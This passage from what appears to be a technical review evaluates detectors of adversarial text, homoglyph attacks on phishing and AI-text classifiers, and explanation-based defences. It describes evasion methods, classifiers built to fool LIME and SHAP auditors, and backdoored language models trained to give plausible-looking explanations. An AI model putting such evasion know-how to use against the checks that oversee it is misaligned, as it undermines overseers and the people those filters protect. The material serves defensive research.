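Tuck and Verma found that masking moves the embedding of an adversarial text about twice as far as that of a benign one. They take this to mean that the altered words are unusually sensitive. But the ratio was nearly the same when GPS masked the words with the largest gradients (1.93) as when it masked words at random (1.88), and the averages cover all masked words, altered or not. So the finding shows that adversarial texts are more sensitive as a whole, which fits the idea that they lie near a decision boundary, but it provides little evidence about the altered words.

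If random words show nearly the same gap in sensitivity, the question is why gradients raise the average accuracy from 78% to 89%. One reason may be that they find the altered words more often. In Yelp reviews with one to six altered words, over 80% of those words were among the 20 with the largest gradients. Another may be that the gradients reveal how confident the classifier is. For two classes, the gradient of the loss at a word j is

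$$\lVert \nabla_j \ell \rVert = (1-p)\,\lVert \nabla_j (z_c - z_o) \rVert$$

where p is the probability of the predicted class and z_c and z_o are the logits of the predicted class and the other class. The factor 1 − p is 0.01 for a text the classifier is 99% sure about and 0.40 for one it is 60% sure about. If the logits respond equally strongly in both texts, the importance scores are 40 times larger in the second. Since many attacks stop just past the boundary, the BiLSTM could recognise them from the size of the importance scores alone.

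Confidence probably doesn't fully explain GPS's results. Another version of GPS, which combines attention weights with gradients of the predicted class's logit, averaged 85% accuracy even though those gradients lack the factor 1 − p. But Tuck and Verma don't report how well the classifier's own probability would separate the two groups, which would be easy to test. An experiment with matched confidence, like the one that cut ML-LOO's AUC to 0.840, would be even better.

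### The false positives of GPS

The main results are accuracies on balanced test sets, without false positive rates. An accuracy of 88.5% on such a set means that the false positive rate and the share of missed attacks add up to 23%, but it isn't enough to work out either one.

One appendix gives more detail for a variant that ranks words with integrated gradients, tested on TextFooler attacks against RoBERTa on news articles. It reports precision and recall (the detection rate). On a balanced set, the two determine the false positive rate:

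$$\text{FPR} = \text{recall}\left(\frac{1}{\text{precision}} - 1\right)$$

With the most accurate settings, recall was 0.92 and precision 0.77, so the detector flagged about 27% of the ordinary articles. With the other three settings, it flagged between 19% and 26%. The standard version of GPS was more accurate on the same task (88.7% against 82.3%), so its false-positive rate may be lower. An operator could also reduce false positives by raising the BiLSTM's threshold, though this would miss more attacks. The variant's AUC of 0.915 suggests there is room to do so, but how much depends on the ROC curve at false-positive rates near zero, where ML-LOO performed poorly on CIFAR-100.

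### Attacks that GPS has not seen

Because a filter will face attacks that its designers didn't anticipate, Tuck and Verma trained GPS on one attack and tested it on another, using film and Yelp reviews. The table gives F1 scores, with the sharpness detector's score on the new attack in the last column.

| Trained on | Tested on | GPS, same attack | GPS, new attack | Sharpness, new attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
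| TextFooler | DeepWordBug | 0.904 | 0.915 | 0.836 |
| DeepWordBug | TextFooler | 0.943 | 0.875 | 0.829 |
| TextFooler | BERT-Attack | 0.904 | 0.839 | 0.839 |
| BERT-Attack | TextFooler | 0.844 | 0.875 | 0.829 |
| BERT-Attack | DeepWordBug | 0.844 | 0.862 | 0.836 |
| DeepWordBug | BERT-Attack | 0.943 | 0.649 | 0.839 |

Five of the six results are good. The last one is a failure, because on a balanced test set a detector that flags every text gets an F1 of 0.667. Tuck and Verma attribute it to DeepWordBug being the weakest of the three attacks, and argue that a detector can't be expected to carry over from a weak attack to a strong one. That is plausible, and it supports training on the hardest attack available. But good results on the training attack can be misleading. The detector with the highest score on the attack it was trained on, 0.943, did worst on an unfamiliar one.

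GPS also transferred between film reviews and Yelp reviews (0.878 in one direction and 0.855 in the other) and between the two classifiers (0.827 and 0.880). Both sets of reviews are about whether someone liked something. The tests don't cover a bigger change, such as training the detector on reviews and then using it on emails or news.

### Misspellings follow a different pattern

In their last set of experiments, the most relevant to lookalike characters, Tuck and Verma tested whether GPS detects attacks better when it is better at finding the words the attack altered. They scored each ranking of words by how near the top it placed the altered ones (a measure called NDCG). For each attack, they then correlated this score with detection accuracy across the 24 combinations of dataset, classifier and ranking method.

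The correlation was clear for the two attacks that replace whole words, at 0.66 for BERT-Attack and 0.52 for TextFooler. For DeepWordBug, which misspells words, it was −0.10, indistinguishable from zero. Locating the changed words therefore does not seem to help when an attack misspells them.

GPS was more accurate on DeepWordBug, which misspells words, than on either of the other attacks. On film reviews, masking 20 random words detected misspelled texts with 93% to 94% accuracy, compared with 96% to 97% when gradients chose the words. The misspellings seem to disturb the representation of the whole text, so masking almost any word reveals them. The result depends on the dataset, since random words gave only 78% to 79% on news and Yelp reviews. Across all attacks, the correlation between finding the altered words and detecting the attack was 0.90 for news, 0.72 for Yelp and a statistically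 insignificant 0.26 for film reviews.

Tuck and Verma conclude that attacks on characters need a different strategy from attacks on words, and suggest combining gradients with attention. The DeepWordBug result is a problem for detectors based on feature agreement, because a good ranking of the altered words did not go with better detection there. A change in the classifier's internal state revealed that these texts were adversarial, and a list of words does not record that change. The tests covered only ordinary misspellings, and homoglyphs may behave differently.

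### The same idea for language models

LLMScan (2024) extends influence measurements to large language models, which write answers instead of choosing a class. It replaces each prompt token and skips each network layer, one at a time, and records how much the model's internal signals or output change. A small classifier learns from these scores to recognise misbehaviour, such as untruthful answers or harmful responses to jailbreak prompts.

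Like GPS, LLMScan needs labelled examples and access to the model's internals, but it detects bad responses, whatever their cause. Its positive cases therefore include a plainly worded question that gets a false answer, but not a prompt full of lookalike characters that gets a harmless one.

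## Character-level evidence: homoglyphs, tokenisation and normalisation

Most of the attacks in those trials replaced whole words or misspelled them. Homoglyphs are harder for a person to notice.

People can read text with much cruder changes than these. In *Text Processing Like Humans Do*, Eger, Şahin and colleagues (2019) swapped characters for similar-looking ones and asked six people to type out the original sentences. Even at the highest setting, with 80% of characters disturbed, participants recovered at least 93% of the text on average. Accents added above or below the letters made almost no difference to them. The same kind of change cut the performance of language-processing systems by up to 82%.

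### How a tokeniser loses a word

Before a classifier such as BERT or RoBERTa processes text, a tokeniser splits it into pieces from a fixed vocabulary, usually a few tens of thousands of entries, and passes the network a number for each piece. A common word has its own entry, while a rarer word is split into several pieces.

How a tokeniser splits a word depends on the exact character codes. BERT's tokeniser takes the longest vocabulary entry that matches the start of a word, then the longest entry that matches what follows, and so on. "Password" is common enough to match a single entry. If its "a" is Cyrillic, the first match can't extend beyond "p", and the rest might split into the Cyrillic letter, "ss" and "word". If the tokeniser reaches a character it has no entry for, it replaces the whole word with an unknown-word marker.

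RoBERTa's tokeniser works on bytes, the units in which a computer stores text. A Latin "a" takes one byte and a Cyrillic "а" takes two. Its vocabulary includes every possible byte, so it never produces the unknown-word marker, but it still breaks the altered word into short, unusual pieces.

Either way, the classifier no longer receives the entry for "password", which held most of what it had learned about the word. Instead it receives either a marker that could stand for any word or pieces that appeared mainly in other contexts during training, such as Russian names. Those pieces may have no effect on the prediction or push it in the wrong direction, as in Cases A and B of the toy example. The surrounding words can partly make up for the loss, because BERT and RoBERTa represent each piece in context.

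### Measured effects on classifiers

*Ontological Instability and Statistical Amplification* tested a RoBERTa classifier that decides whether a person or a language model wrote a text. The attack replaced a growing share of the letters in machine-written texts with homoglyphs. Before the attack, the classifier recognised all of these texts as machine-written, with an average score of 0.98 out of 1.

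| Letters replaced | Replacements per text | Texts that evaded detection | Average score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 15 | 13% | 0.87 |
| 10% | 30 | 32% | 0.68 |
| 15% | 45 | 40% | 0.60 |
| 20% | 60 | 41% | 0.59 |
| 30% | 89 | 41% | 0.58 |

Detection fell from 100% to 59% as the rate rose to 20%, then levelled off. In every row, the average score almost exactly equals the share of texts detected. We would expect this if nearly every text scored close to 0 or 1, so the classifier was probably very confident in its wrong answers on the texts that got through. Detectors that look for inputs just past the decision boundary would have trouble catching such texts.

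The classifier was also badly calibrated. At the same threshold, it labelled 76% of formal human-written texts as machine-written, so its perfect detection rate before the attack overstates how well it distinguished human from machine text.

The attack also altered much more of the text than partial keyword preservation would. If each letter has a 20% chance of replacement, only about a third of five-letter words stay intact.

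Kushnerov, Shevchuk and colleagues (2026), in *Comparative Benchmarking of Deep Learning Architectures for Detecting Adversarial Attacks*, compared eight neural networks that flag malicious prompts to language models. They trained the networks on a balanced set of 39,234 prompts. Six of the networks have a vocabulary of the 20,000 most frequent words and treat any other string as unknown. The other two process one character at a time. The researchers measured robustness as a ratio:

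$$\rho = \frac{F1_{\text{altered}}}{F1_{\text{clean}}}$$

A ρ of 1 means the alteration did no harm. Under homoglyph substitution, ρ was 0.02 for a word-level ResNet, which recognised almost none of the altered malicious prompts, and 0.22 for a word-level convolutional network. Both character-level networks scored 0.98 or 0.99. Putting a space between every two characters lowered ρ to 0.61 for a word-level transformer and left it at 1.00 for one of the character-level networks.

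The figures of 0.02 and 0.22 come from word-level networks, where the word disappears completely. They don't apply to BERT and RoBERTa, which still receive pieces of the word.

The effect also depends on what a detector measures. La Cava and Tagarelli (2026), in *Luminol-AIDetect*, tested three detectors of machine-written text that rely on how predictable the text is to a language model. The table shows the share of machine-written texts each detector missed, averaged over eight kinds of text.

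| Detector | Unaltered | Misspellings | Homoglyphs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Binoculars | 1.7% | 0.7% | 97.9% |
| Fast-DetectGPT | 4.4% | 5.0% | 97.9% |
| *Luminol-AIDetect* | 3.1% | 2.8% | 0.6% |

The last detector shuffles the sentences of a text and compares its predictability before and after. La Cava and Tagarelli suggest that the shuffling cancels out character-level noise. But the detector missed fewer texts with homoglyphs than without, so the homoglyphs themselves may have made it more likely to label a text machine-written. The benchmark altered only machine-written texts, so the results don't show whether the detector would also flag human-written texts that contain homoglyphs.

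In the first two rows, misspellings barely affected these two detectors but homoglyphs defeated them almost completely, so a result obtained with typing errors may not hold for homoglyphs.

### One phishing email, explained three ways

In *A Robust and Explainable Transformer-Based Framework for Phishing Email Detection*, Sajad (2025) compared explanations of the same email before and after character changes, using two versions of DistilBERT trained on about 18,650 emails. The standard version was trained on clean text. For the hardened version, Sajad corrupted about 10% of the characters in 30% of the training emails and added small adversarial changes to the network's internal representation of the words.

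The hardening worked well against random noise. With 20% of the characters in the test emails corrupted, accuracy fell from 98.0% to 54.5% for the standard version and from 98.1% to 93.2% for the hardened one. (Labelling every email legitimate would have scored about 61%.)

The email warns of "unauthorized actions linked to your account" and threatens legal escalation unless the reader confirms their identity within 30 minutes. Sajad wrote two altered variants by hand. The first drops the word "security" and contains "acc0unt" and "reslt". The second drops "unauthorized" and contains "acount", "conffirm" and "$ervice". A careful reader could notice these typing errors, digits and symbols, none of which is a Unicode homoglyph.

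Both classifiers still labelled both variants as phishing. The standard classifier's confidence fell from 0.99 to 0.96 and 0.98 on the two variants, and the hardened classifier's fell from 0.99 to 0.98 on both.

The explanations changed much more. Sajad listed the ten tokens with the largest weights according to LIME (with 1,000 copies), SHAP and integrated gradients. With integrated gradients, the standard classifier's top tokens for the original email included "your", "failure", "security" and "team". For the first variant, the list began with "to", "detected" and "and", and included "res", a fragment of "reslt". "Your" and "failure" switched from counting towards phishing to counting against it.

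Sajad didn't compute a measure of stability. The published lists make it possible to count how many of the ten entries for the original email reappear for each variant:

| Method | Standard, first variant | Standard, second variant | Hardened, first variant | Hardened, second variant |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LIME | 6 | 6 | 5 | 7 |
| SHAP | 5 | 3 | 5 | 4 |
| Integrated gradients | 4 | 4 | 6 | 6 |

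He concludes that the hardened classifier's explanations are substantially more stable. The counts support this for integrated gradients, but the totals differ by only one entry for SHAP and are the same for LIME.

LIME also gave altered words weights against phishing. In the hardened classifier, "account" had a weight of +0.10 towards phishing, but "acc0unt" and "acount" each had a weight of −0.08. In the standard classifier, "acount" was the strongest word against phishing, at −0.24. These results match the assumption in Case B of the toy example that a disguised keyword could count as evidence for the wrong class.

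The size of the weights changed too. In the standard classifier, LIME's weight for "your" rose from 0.05 in the original email to 0.41 and 0.49 in the variants. The original contains so many signs of phishing that deleting random words rarely changes the output. When a few of those signs are damaged or removed, the verdict depends much more on the remaining words. The confidence score barely reflected this change, so the explanations provided extra information. A detector could use the size of the weights as a signal, but honest emails with only a few suspicious words may well produce large weights too.

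We can also calculate this email's feature agreement, which is the share of the explanation's top words that are reference keywords. Suppose the reference keywords are "account", "confirm", "identity", "security" and "unauthorized", and we count only words that push towards phishing. For both classifiers, LIME's top five words include three keywords for the original email and two for the first variant. For the second variant, each published list has only four words that push towards phishing, and two of them are keywords.

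A threshold of 0.5 would therefore pass the original at 3/5 and flag the first variant at 2/5. But the scores differ by only one word, about as much as changed between runs of LIME on the long film reviews. And if the list included "legal", the first variant would also score 3/5.

This is moderate agreement, about what the toy calculation gave. The evidence is thin because it comes from one email and neither variant fooled either classifier. Sajad also deleted a keyword from each variant, so the effects of the deletions and the character changes can't be separated. None of the studies described so far measures LIME's fidelity on text with homoglyphs, so the claim that such text keeps a moderate fidelity score is supported only by calculation and indirect evidence like this.

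### What a person sees in the explanation

An explanation can also mislead its reader. "Acc0unt" looks odd in a list of words, but if the sender had used a Cyrillic letter instead of a zero, the list would appear to show the ordinary word "account" as evidence that the email is legitimate. An analyst might conclude that the model had learned a wrong association for the word and retrain the classifier, when the cause was one character in one message.

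If the disguised word has a weight near zero, it will probably be missing from the list. A display that colours the words of the message by weight would make it look like an ordinary, unimportant word.

SHAP and integrated gradients, as Sajad applied them, give weights to pieces of words, which causes a different confusion. For the first variant, SHAP gave the fragment "acc" a small positive weight in the standard classifier, while LIME gave the whole word "acc0unt" a negative one. Someone who took "acc" for "account" would think the word still counted towards phishing. Some tools rejoin the pieces and add up their weights, so a split word containing a homoglyph looks like the intact word on screen.

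Word fragments aren't a reliable sign of tampering either. SHAP's list for the original email includes "es", and its list for the first variant includes "cala". Both seem to come from "escalation", which Sajad hadn't altered.

Software that compares strings can also fail without warning. In a second experiment from *Ontological Instability and Statistical Amplification*, a program extracted the verbs from texts in which 30% of the letters were homoglyphs. It failed outright on only 5% of the texts, but the Jaccard index between the verbs it found before and after the attack was 0.30. If the two lists were equally long, fewer than half of the original verbs survived. The program's output gave no sign of this. The keyword count in the toy example failed in the same way when it missed the disguised "verify".

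A display can reduce the confusion by marking every character from an unexpected alphabet, or by showing the code of each unusual character next to the word.

Turning the explanation into sentences adds another step that can go wrong. Sajad passed LIME's top ten words, the verdict and the confidence to a small language model, Flan-T5-Small, which wrote a short summary for the user. In his six examples, the three emails that the classifier labelled legitimate all got the same explanation, that the message "appears routine and contains no social-engineering cues or suspicious tokens". One of the three was a phishing email that asked the reader to open an attached document. It contained no altered characters, so this failure can happen without a homoglyph attack.

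Thirty people who tried the system rated its explanations 4.34 out of 5 on average for clarifying the result. The questionnaire asked about clarity and focus, so the score doesn't show whether the explanations helped anyone recognise a wrong verdict.

Another of the six examples is a legitimate security alert that the classifier labelled phishing with a confidence of 0.59. LIME's list of influential words for it includes "security", "secure" and "account", all pushing towards phishing. That list would closely match a list of phishing keywords even though the classifier was wrong.

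### Checking and cleaning the characters first

A filter can look for the attack in the characters themselves, before any classifier or explanation is involved. The simplest step is Unicode normalisation, which replaces variant forms of a character with one standard form. The common version, NFKC, converts full-width letters and joined letters such as "ﬁ" to ordinary ones. It doesn't change a Cyrillic "а", which is a separate letter and not a variant of the Latin one. In the RoBERTa test, 41% of the attacked texts evaded detection both with and without NFKC.

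Confusable mapping replaces lookalike characters with their Latin counterparts before tokenisation. The researchers made a table of common lookalikes, such as the Cyrillic letters that resemble "c" and "e", and used it to cut evasion from 41% to 2%. This is the clearest result for any defence against homoglyphs, and the mapping needs no explanation method or extra queries to the classifier. However, the researchers made both the attack and the table, so evasion may be higher than 2% with characters that a filter's designers hadn't thought of.

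Unicode Technical Standard 39, on security, includes a much longer list of lookalikes for checking whether two strings could be mistaken for each other. Using it to rewrite a whole email would damage ordinary text, since it treats "m" as a lookalike of "rn". Even a short table damages mail that includes Russian or Greek, because replacing every Cyrillic "а" breaks genuine Russian words. A table of lookalike letters from other alphabets also doesn't correct misspellings such as "acount".

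A filter can also flag suspicious text instead of repairing it. Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *LLM-enabled Applications Require System-Level Threat Monitoring*, propose logging three warning signs: a large difference between a text and its normalised form, an unusually high number of tokens per character, and invisible characters. This is a position paper that doesn't test the signs, and each would miss some attacks.

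- **Difference after normalisation:** with NFKC, the difference is zero for the Cyrillic letters in the RoBERTa test.
- **Tokens per character:** one disguised word hardly changes the ratio for a whole message. If an email of 600 characters has 130 tokens and one word goes from one token to four, the ratio rises from 0.217 to 0.222. With a tokeniser that replaces the whole word with a single unknown-word marker, it doesn't rise at all. Names, codes and foreign words also break into many pieces, so a low threshold would flag a lot of honest mail.
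- **Invisible characters:** the count finds characters that someone has inserted between letters, but it stays at zero when the sender only replaces letters.

Computing the token ratio separately for each word would avoid the dilution, at the cost of more false alarms from rare words.

Spelling correction covers more kinds of alteration. Kulal, Arannonu and colleagues (2025), in *Robust ML-based Detection of Conventional, LLM-Generated, and Adversarial Phishing Emails*, compared two ways of cleaning emails before classification. Basic cleaning converts the text to lower case and removes numbers, special characters and common function words. Advanced cleaning then corrects spelling, with at most two edits per word, and splits words that have run together. For example, basic cleaning turns "acc0unt" into "accunt", which the spelling corrector can change to "account".

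They attacked about 500 phishing emails with DeepWordBug, the misspelling attack from the earlier trials, and cleaned the emails that fooled the classifier. The table shows how many of the cleaned emails the classifier recognised as phishing.

| Classifier | Basic cleaning | Advanced cleaning |
|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression | 16% | 94% |
| Random forest | 16% | 87% |
| Small neural network | 18% | 89% |

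Basic cleaning recovered only 15% to 22% of the emails across five classifiers when another attack mixed homoglyphs with inserted, deleted and substituted characters.

These attacks searched for changes that fool the classifier without the cleaning step, so the recovery rates apply to a sender who doesn't know about the cleaning.

Correction also has drawbacks on ordinary mail. Kulal and colleagues report that advanced cleaning improves the classifiers overall, but on emails from a later period than the training data, their best classifier had an F1 of 86.6% with basic cleaning and 84.4% with advanced cleaning. Its precision and recall imply that the false positive rate rose from about 3.6% to 5.5%. A spelling corrector can change an unusual name or technical term into a common word, and it also erases odd spellings that might have helped identify phishing.

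The last option is a classifier that doesn't depend on intact words, such as Sajad's hardened DistilBERT or the character-level networks. These classifiers resist character changes, but Kushnerov and colleagues found that they can be worse at capturing meaning. On a set of malicious prompts whose intent is hard to see from individual words, a word-level network reached an accuracy of 0.95 and a character-level one 0.61. On 1,500 heavily obfuscated prompts, the word-level network that had done best on clean text reached only 0.21. The character-level network reached 0.55, so it still missed nearly half of the prompts.

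## Trials against attackers who target the explanation

Most of the attacks described so far tried to change only the prediction, and any change in the explanation was a side effect. XAIFooler targeted the explanation instead. An attacker who knows that a filter checks explanations can try to change the prediction and also get past the check. Explanation-based detectors have mostly done badly in tests against attackers who know the defence, which are called adaptive evaluations.

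### AmI and the dispute over it

AmI (Attacks Meet Interpretability; Tao and colleagues, 2018) looks for altered photographs in a face recognition system. Its premise is similar to that of feature agreement, that a sound prediction should rest on features people recognise, here eyes, noses and mouths. Ma, Ye and Mehnaz (2023) describe the method in *Attacks Meet Interpretability (AmI) Evaluation and Findings*. For each facial feature, AmI finds the neurons that react when the feature changes and stay the same when only the rest of the face changes. It then builds a second copy of the network in which those neurons are stronger and the others weaker. If the two networks identify different people, AmI flags the photograph. Tao and colleagues reported detection rates between 85% and 98%.

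Carlini (2019), in *Is AmI (Attacks Meet Interpretability) Robust to Adversarial Examples?*, showed that AmI is not robust to untargeted attacks, which succeed if the system names any wrong person. He altered each photograph to fool the original network with high confidence, ignoring AmI, then checked whether the second network made the same mistake and tried again if it didn't. This worked for every photograph, so AmI's detection rate was 0%, lower than its false positive rate of 9.9%. The changes were about a third of the size that most other work allows.

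The median photograph took 25 attempts. If every attempt had the same chance of success, that chance was about 3%, so AmI stopped roughly 97% of single attempts. This is compatible with the high detection rates that Tao and colleagues reported. The two results differ mainly in whether the attacker can try again, as a sender of phishing messages usually can.

Ma and colleagues defended the idea behind AmI and blamed its settings. A parameter called β controls how much the second network strengthens the chosen neurons, and a smaller β strengthens them more. For a neuron whose activity is one standard deviation above the minimum, the factor is 1.17 at the default β of 60 and 1.33 at β = 5. With the default they couldn't reproduce the published results, but they matched them exactly by choosing β separately for each attack:

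| Attack | Reported in 2018 | With β = 60 | β that reproduces the report |
|---|---|---|---|
| Patch, first version | 97% | 19% | 8 |
| Patch, second version | 98% | 40% | 8 |
| Glasses, first version | 85% | 36% | 19 |
| Glasses, second version | 85% | 44% | 16.5 |
| FGSM | 91% | 66% | 12 |
| BIM | 90% | 61% | 14 |

A working system doesn't know which attack it faces, so it can't choose β this way.

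They also found that β = 5 caught all four of the examples that had evaded AmI when they repeated Carlini's attack. They object that Carlini counted only photographs on which both networks made the same mistake. I don't think this is a strong objection, since an attacker wants to find exactly such photographs. The four examples had also evaded the detector at β = 60, and a fair test of β = 5 would let the attacker search for new examples.

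In a follow-up study, *Enhancing Adversarial Example Detection Through Model Explanation*, Ma and Ye (2025) ran Carlini's code on 6,705 photographs. At the new setting of β = 5, AmI flagged all 1,320 that fooled the original network, but it also flagged 4,948 (92%) of the 5,385 that the network still classified correctly. Those photographs had been through the attack too, so the rate for untouched ones may be lower. Even so, AmI flagged so many photographs that catching every successful attack is weak evidence that it can tell attacks from other inputs.

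At β = 60, AmI flagged only 10 of the 4,251 correctly classified photographs, but the count included just 13 photographs that fooled the network. The original network's mistakes don't depend on β, so the photographs counted at the two settings must differ, and the results can't be compared directly. In a few other cases, AmI's verdicts also varied with the operating system and software framework.

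Carlini urges researchers to find out why an attack failed before they call a defence effective. He broke AmI with an attack that ignored the defence, because nothing stronger was needed, but he warns that future defences shouldn't claim security based on such attacks alone. PASA, for example, did far worse against an attack designed with it in mind. The AmI dispute also shows that a designer has to fix the settings before seeing the attacks and report false positives on untouched inputs at those settings.

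### Altered text that keeps its explanation

AdvChar is an attack on text classifiers that come with an explainer. It replaces characters with similar-looking ones, aiming to produce a wrong label while keeping the explanation close to the original. Abdukhamidov, Abuhmed and colleagues (2025) tested it on seven classifiers, including BERT and GPT-2, with sentences from film reviews, news articles and questions from Yahoo Answers. The table shows how often the label changed, as an average over the classifiers for film reviews and news articles and as a range for Yahoo Answers.

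| Explainer | Film reviews | News | Questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| LIME | 70% | 75% | 75% to 81% |
| Saliency maps | 73% | 69% | 60% to 71% |
| SHAP | 65% | 53% | 45% to 55% |

With LIME, the attack changed about two characters per text. The classifiers' average confidence in their wrong answers was 90% on film reviews and 82% on news.

Abdukhamidov and colleagues measured similarity with the Jaccard index, which they call intersection over union. When the attack targeted the explanation, the index between the LIME explanations of the original and altered text was about 0.7 to 0.8. For TextBugger, an older character-level attack that ignores the explanation, it was only 0.28 to 0.36 on film reviews. This gives limited support to the premise of explanation-based detection, because an ordinary attack did change the explanation considerably.

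If the two lists are equally long, an index of 0.75 means they share about 86% of their words. When Burger and colleagues ran LIME again on the same film review, nearly as large a share of the words stayed in the list. Their reviews were much longer, so the comparison is rough, but it suggests AdvChar changes an explanation about as much as LIME's own sampling does.

### Why feature agreement can't see it

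Suppose two lists of k words have a Jaccard index of J. They share 2J/(1 + J) of their words, so their agreement with any fixed list of reference keywords can differ by at most the rest:

$$|\text{FA}_k(x') - \text{FA}_k(x)| \le \frac{1-J}{1+J}$$

At J = 0.75 the limit is 0.14, which is less than one word in a top-five list. The formula doesn't depend on the reference list, so a better list wouldn't help. A detector that flags low agreement will flag altered texts about as often as the originals.

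This assumes that the detector converts lookalike characters before comparing words. If it compares exact strings, agreement drops by about one word, but then the unusual spelling triggers the alarm, and a filter could check for that without running LIME.

It also assumes that the reference list stays the same when the label changes. A detector that uses the list for the predicted class might do better. If a classifier labels a review negative but the explanation still consists of "charming" and "funny", the explanation doesn't match the label. AdvChar wasn't tested against such a detector, and the Jaccard index doesn't measure whether the words push towards the new label or away from it.

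A phishing filter can't use this check. The "legitimate" class has no characteristic words, and flagging mail classified as legitimate because it contains phishing keywords would also flag honest notices, as in Case A of the toy example.

AdvChar's attacker can submit any text and see the explanation for it. A mail filter doesn't show senders its explanations, so attacks on it would probably succeed less often. A sender could practise on another classifier, but texts made to fool one classifier fooled a different one in from 4% to 72% of cases.

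Checking texts with a second explainer that the attacker didn't target might help. For film reviews that AdvChar had prepared against LIME, the overlap measured with SHAP was as low as 0.12. It is unclear how much of this is due to the attack, because the paper doesn't specify which two explanations the score compares. If it compares LIME's with SHAP's, a low score may only show that the two methods disagree. The protection is weaker when LIME is the second explainer, since texts prepared against saliency maps scored up to 0.71 with it.

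The defences that worked best in these tests didn't use explanations. Normalising the text before classification, including confusable mapping, cut the attack success rate on film reviews from an average of 68% to 22% for GPT-2, 75% to 14% for BERT and 69% to 18% for DistilBERT. Training the classifiers briefly on texts with random odd symbols cut it to about 25%. Abdukhamidov and colleagues attribute the remaining successes partly to characters missing from the mapping table, and an attacker who knew the table could look for more of them.

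### When the model is dishonest

AdvChar alters only the input, and LIME accurately explains an unmodified classifier. In the opposite case, the classifier's owner wants to mislead whoever is checking it. *Fooling LIME and SHAP* (Slack, Hilgard and colleagues, 2020) considers a company that wants to use a biased classifier for bail or credit decisions. A regulator can't look inside the classifier, but can query it and run LIME or SHAP on the answers.

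When Slack and colleagues plotted real records together with the altered copies that LIME makes of them, the two groups were clearly separate, so a program can learn to tell them apart. A classifier's owner can then make it biased on real people but unbiased on the altered copies. In tests with data on criminal defendants, crime rates and credit applicants, such classifiers kept their bias while their explanations looked harmless. LIME was easier to fool than SHAP.

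*Unfooling Perturbation-Based Post Hoc Explainers* (Carmichael and Scheirer, 2023) presents a method for detecting classifiers that switch rules to fool the explainer. For each of the explainer's copies, the method finds the most similar real records and checks whether the classifier's answer fits its answers for those records. A classifier that switches rules gives many answers that don't fit. The score below is the difference between how odd the answers look on copies and on real records. Where a cell has two numbers, they are for two versions of the harmless rule.

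| Data | LIME, nothing hidden | LIME, hidden bias | SHAP, nothing hidden | SHAP, hidden bias |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Criminal defendants | 0.11 | 0.30 / 0.30 | −0.02 | 0.20 / 0.25 |
| Credit applicants | 0.07 | 0.18 | −0.05 | 0.12 |
| Crime rates | 0.09 | 0.12 / 0.12 | 0.00 | 0.13 / 0.12 |

The method detects every hidden bias with no false alarms if the threshold is between 0.11 and 0.12 for LIME, or between 0.00 and 0.12 for SHAP. The LIME range is only 0.01 wide, and the researchers found it from these same results, which include only three classifiers without a hidden bias. I would not expect a threshold of 0.115 to work on a fourth dataset.

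Their second tool is more convincing. It replaces the copies that have odd answers with new ones before LIME fits its surrogate model. On the data about defendants, LIME then showed again that race was driving the predictions. The method needs a supply of realistic records and many queries, and Carmichael and Scheirer didn't test it against an owner who applies the trick only now and then.

FISCAR looks for the same kind of deception with a fidelity score. Tang, Esnaola and Panoutsos, in *Fidelity as a Scalar Representation for Post-Hoc XAI*, turn each explanation into one number:

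$$V = \sum_{m=1}^{d}\left[f(x) - f_m(x)\right]^2$$

Here d is the number of features and f_m(x) is the classifier's average output when only the m top-ranked features keep their values. V is related to sufficiency, but summed over every possible value of m. FISCAR measures how much V varies over 20 explanations of the same input, regardless of how large V is. V varies more for a classifier that switches rules.

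On average, the variance was higher for the deceptive classifiers than for the unbiased ones. With LIME, the difference was 0.50 on the defendants' data and 6.05 on the credit data. With SHAP, it was 0.08 and 0.11. These averages don't show how many individual inputs a threshold would classify correctly. The scales also differ so much that each dataset needs its own threshold, which Tang and colleagues learn from 10% of the test inputs. To do this, they need examples of both the deceptive and the unbiased classifier.

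Neither method would help much against an altered email. The filter's classifier applies the same rule to the email and to LIME's copies of it, so there is no switch between rules to detect. V would vary between runs because LIME samples randomly, just as it varies for legitimate email.

### Backdoors and written reasons

A backdoor combines the two kinds of deception. The attacker tampers with the training data so that the model behaves normally until a secret trigger, such as an odd word or sentence, appears in the input, and then gives the label the attacker chose. Testing on clean data won't reveal the backdoor because that data doesn't contain the trigger.

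Liu and Zou (2026), in *When Explanations Betray Backdoors*, use language models as classifiers and ask them for a label and a one-sentence summary of the answer. Their score, Groundedness Drift, is high when the summary has little to do with the input:

$$D = 1 - \max(G_{lex}, G_{tfidf})$$

G_lex is the share of the summary's content words that also occur in the input, and G_tfidf is the summary's highest TF-IDF similarity to any clause of the input. Both check agreement using the input itself as the reference, so nobody has to write a keyword list. The threshold is set separately for each predicted label, using 256 clean examples.

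They tested two models with seven billion parameters, Qwen2.5 and Mistral, on five datasets with four kinds of trigger. Without the check, at least 98.7% of the inputs with triggers got the attacker's label. In 37 of the 40 combinations, at most 2% of these inputs both got that label and passed the check. The worst result was 50%, for one trigger on news articles with Qwen. The check flagged at most 3.7% of clean inputs. The attackers had trained the models to give a false label but had ignored the summary, which often no longer matched the text.

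Liu and Zou then let the attacker train the summary too, so that it looked grounded in the article, but only for Qwen on the news articles. For three of the four triggers the AUC fell below 0.5, so inputs with triggers tended to look better grounded than clean ones. When the detector flagged a tenth of clean inputs, it missed 69% to 92% of the attacks.

A second check, Unsupported Groundedness, looks harder at whatever the first one lets through. It asks the model to quote the passages that support its label. Then it has the model classify the quotes alone, the article without the quotes, and separate parts of the article, and it looks for contradictions. This takes up to 12 calls to the model per article. The AUC rose to between 0.63 and 0.67:

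| Clean inputs flagged | Attacks that pass, first check only | Attacks that pass, with the second check |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 69% to 92% | 46% to 63% |
| 20% | 46% to 86% | 43% to 51% |

That result is better than nothing, but too weak for a filter that blocks messages alone. The weakness is built in because the attacker trained the model that answers the follow-up questions. An accurate quotation can even contain the trigger. Liu and Zou call explanations "traces, not certificates" and recommend using the checks to decide what a person should review. The threshold set on clean data roughly limits false alarms, but it doesn't guarantee how many attacks are caught.

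### A guarantee for classifiers that vote

Wang and Jia (2026), in *EnsembleSHAP*, do offer a guarantee, for one type of classifier. It shows a base classifier, such as BERT, many random selections of the words in a text, with the rest masked, and takes a majority vote. In their tests each selection keeps 20% of the words. The importance of word i for the winning label ŷ is

$$\alpha_i = \frac{1}{d}\Pr(\text{vote for } \hat y \mid i \text{ in the selection})$$

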